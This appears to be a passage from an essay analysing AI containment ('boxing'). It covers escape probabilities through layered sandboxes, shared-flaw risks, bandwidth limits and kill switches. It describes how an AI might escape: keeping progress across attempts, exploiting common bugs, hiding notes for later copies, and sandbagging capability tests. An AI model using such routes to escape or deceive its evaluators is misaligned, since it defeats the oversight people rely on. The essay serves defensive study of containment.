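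| Independent attempts | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Practically certain | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Another layer lets the operators tolerate ten times as many attempts, but a computer can make attempts very quickly, and people are slow to add layers.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Every attempt fails if a layer has no hole, but if there is one, the AI may learn a little from each failure. So the 63% could be much too high for a well-verified box and much too low for a box with a hole that takes many attempts to find.

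The AI may not have to get through all the layers in a single attempt. If it can keep its progress, it needs an average of 10 attempts for each of the three layers, or 30 in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs an average of 1,000. The agents that attacked Hugging Face saved their progress on a message board. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had already confirmed in tests that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself.

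A shared flaw makes the calculation even less accurate. Suppose each layer still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from one bug in an operating system that all three layers use. The box then fails about 5% of the time, 50 times as often as it would with three independent layers. A fourth layer on the same operating system would make almost no difference. Three layers that one team built from the same components may therefore be little safer than one.

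### What the defenders can choose

The operators of a box have some advantages over companies defending ordinary networks. They choose the hardware, software and location, and can remove whatever the AI doesn't need. *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) calls a sandbox "a specification, not a law of physics", because the software that enforces it has bugs of its own. It recommends giving the AI all the files it needs beforehand, leaving no network path, and having a kill switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. With no network cable, a software bug can't open a wired connection, although someone may still plug a cable in.

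In the three-layer example, wiping the machine after every failed attempt raises the average number of attempts needed to escape from 30 to 1,000. If the operators also limit the AI to ten runs, with a fresh copy each time, the chance of an escape is about 1%. But these measures work only if the AI can't hide notes for its next copy, and if somebody notices when it has broken through the first layer.

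Cutting the power ends an escape attempt immediately, provided that nothing important has already left the machine. Operators can also limit how fast data leaves. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which would take about six months to copy over a connection that carries a million bits per second. An AI might still do harm by sending something much smaller, such as a short malicious program or a message to an accomplice, but a slow connection makes it difficult for the whole system to leave unnoticed.

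All these advantages shrink as the AI becomes more useful. A company that wants a popular product will run the AI millions of times, connect it to tools and let it remember earlier work. More boxes also mean more chances for one of them to fail. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes having several isolated superintelligences check one another, but concedes that this raises the risk that at least one escapes.

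*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that finding ways to help defenders is more useful than asking whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand. That is good advice for designing a box, but someone deciding whether to switch on the AI inside still needs to know which side has the upper hand, especially if a single escape could be irreversible.

The argument that containment is practically unwinnable therefore seems convincing for a far superhuman AI that runs constantly on millions of lines of ordinary code, but much less so for one short run on a small, verified system with no network. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much better the AI is than the people and tools that checked its containment, and nobody can measure that for an AI that doesn't exist yet.

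### Boxes that work up to a point

Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that containment is worth having even though it may be unreliable. They wrote that measures too weak to hold a superintelligence could still reduce the risk from earlier systems, and that developers would be more willing to adopt them.

They also suggested tightening the restrictions as an AI becomes more capable. Past some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an AI they don't trust. At a higher level, people should treat even its log files and performance figures with great care.

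This is sensible, but Babcock and colleagues don't say where those levels are, and no one else knows either. The level at which a box fails depends on the box as well as the AI. An AI could also be poor at most things but exceptionally good at finding bugs, so a test of general intelligence might give the wrong answer. Babcock and colleagues warn that the first AI with human-level general intelligence might come as a surprise, from a design meant for narrower tasks, and that its developers might be running it without suitable precautions. They therefore want a container to be able to hold an AI that turns out to be significantly more intelligent than expected.

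Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived. They base this on Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide for every program whether it is superintelligent. Again, this doesn't prevent anyone from testing a particular AI, but in practice the AI may not cooperate. Babcock and colleagues expect an AI that knows it is being tested to try to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is meant to detect. If the test decides whether a weak box is good enough, a capable AI has a reason to appear less capable than it is.

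Terrisse guesses there is a 95% chance that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond any such level, would find a flaw even in a cryptographic box that had a proof and the approval of thousands of experts. The guess rests mainly on earlier schemes that failed in practice, such as the 131-B2.

Those failures show that a proof and a consensus of experts aren't enough, but they don't show that 19 boxes out of 20 would fail. Nobody has a sample of superintelligences attacking boxes proven secure, and an estimate of 50% or 99.9% would fit the same evidence. Still, an operator would need a failure rate below roughly 1% before relying on the box alone, and it would take a lot of confidence to put the rate that low.

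Terrisse concludes that the box would have about a 5% chance of preventing the extinction of all life on Earth in that scenario. A 5% chance is far better than none if somebody is going to run a superintelligence anyway, but it is far too low to justify running one.

Partial safety is valuable even when the possible harm is existential, because a 1% risk of extinction is much better than a 10% risk. Yampolskiy writes that there is no such thing as partial safety in these cases, which is wrong if taken literally. But partial safety can backfire if people trust it too much. Suppose a company without a box is cautious, and has only a 5% chance of running a dangerous AI. If it runs the AI, the AI will certainly escape. With a box that holds 90% of the time, the company feels safer, and the chance that it runs the AI rises to 60%. The overall risk of an escape is then 6%, slightly higher than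 the 5% risk without the box.
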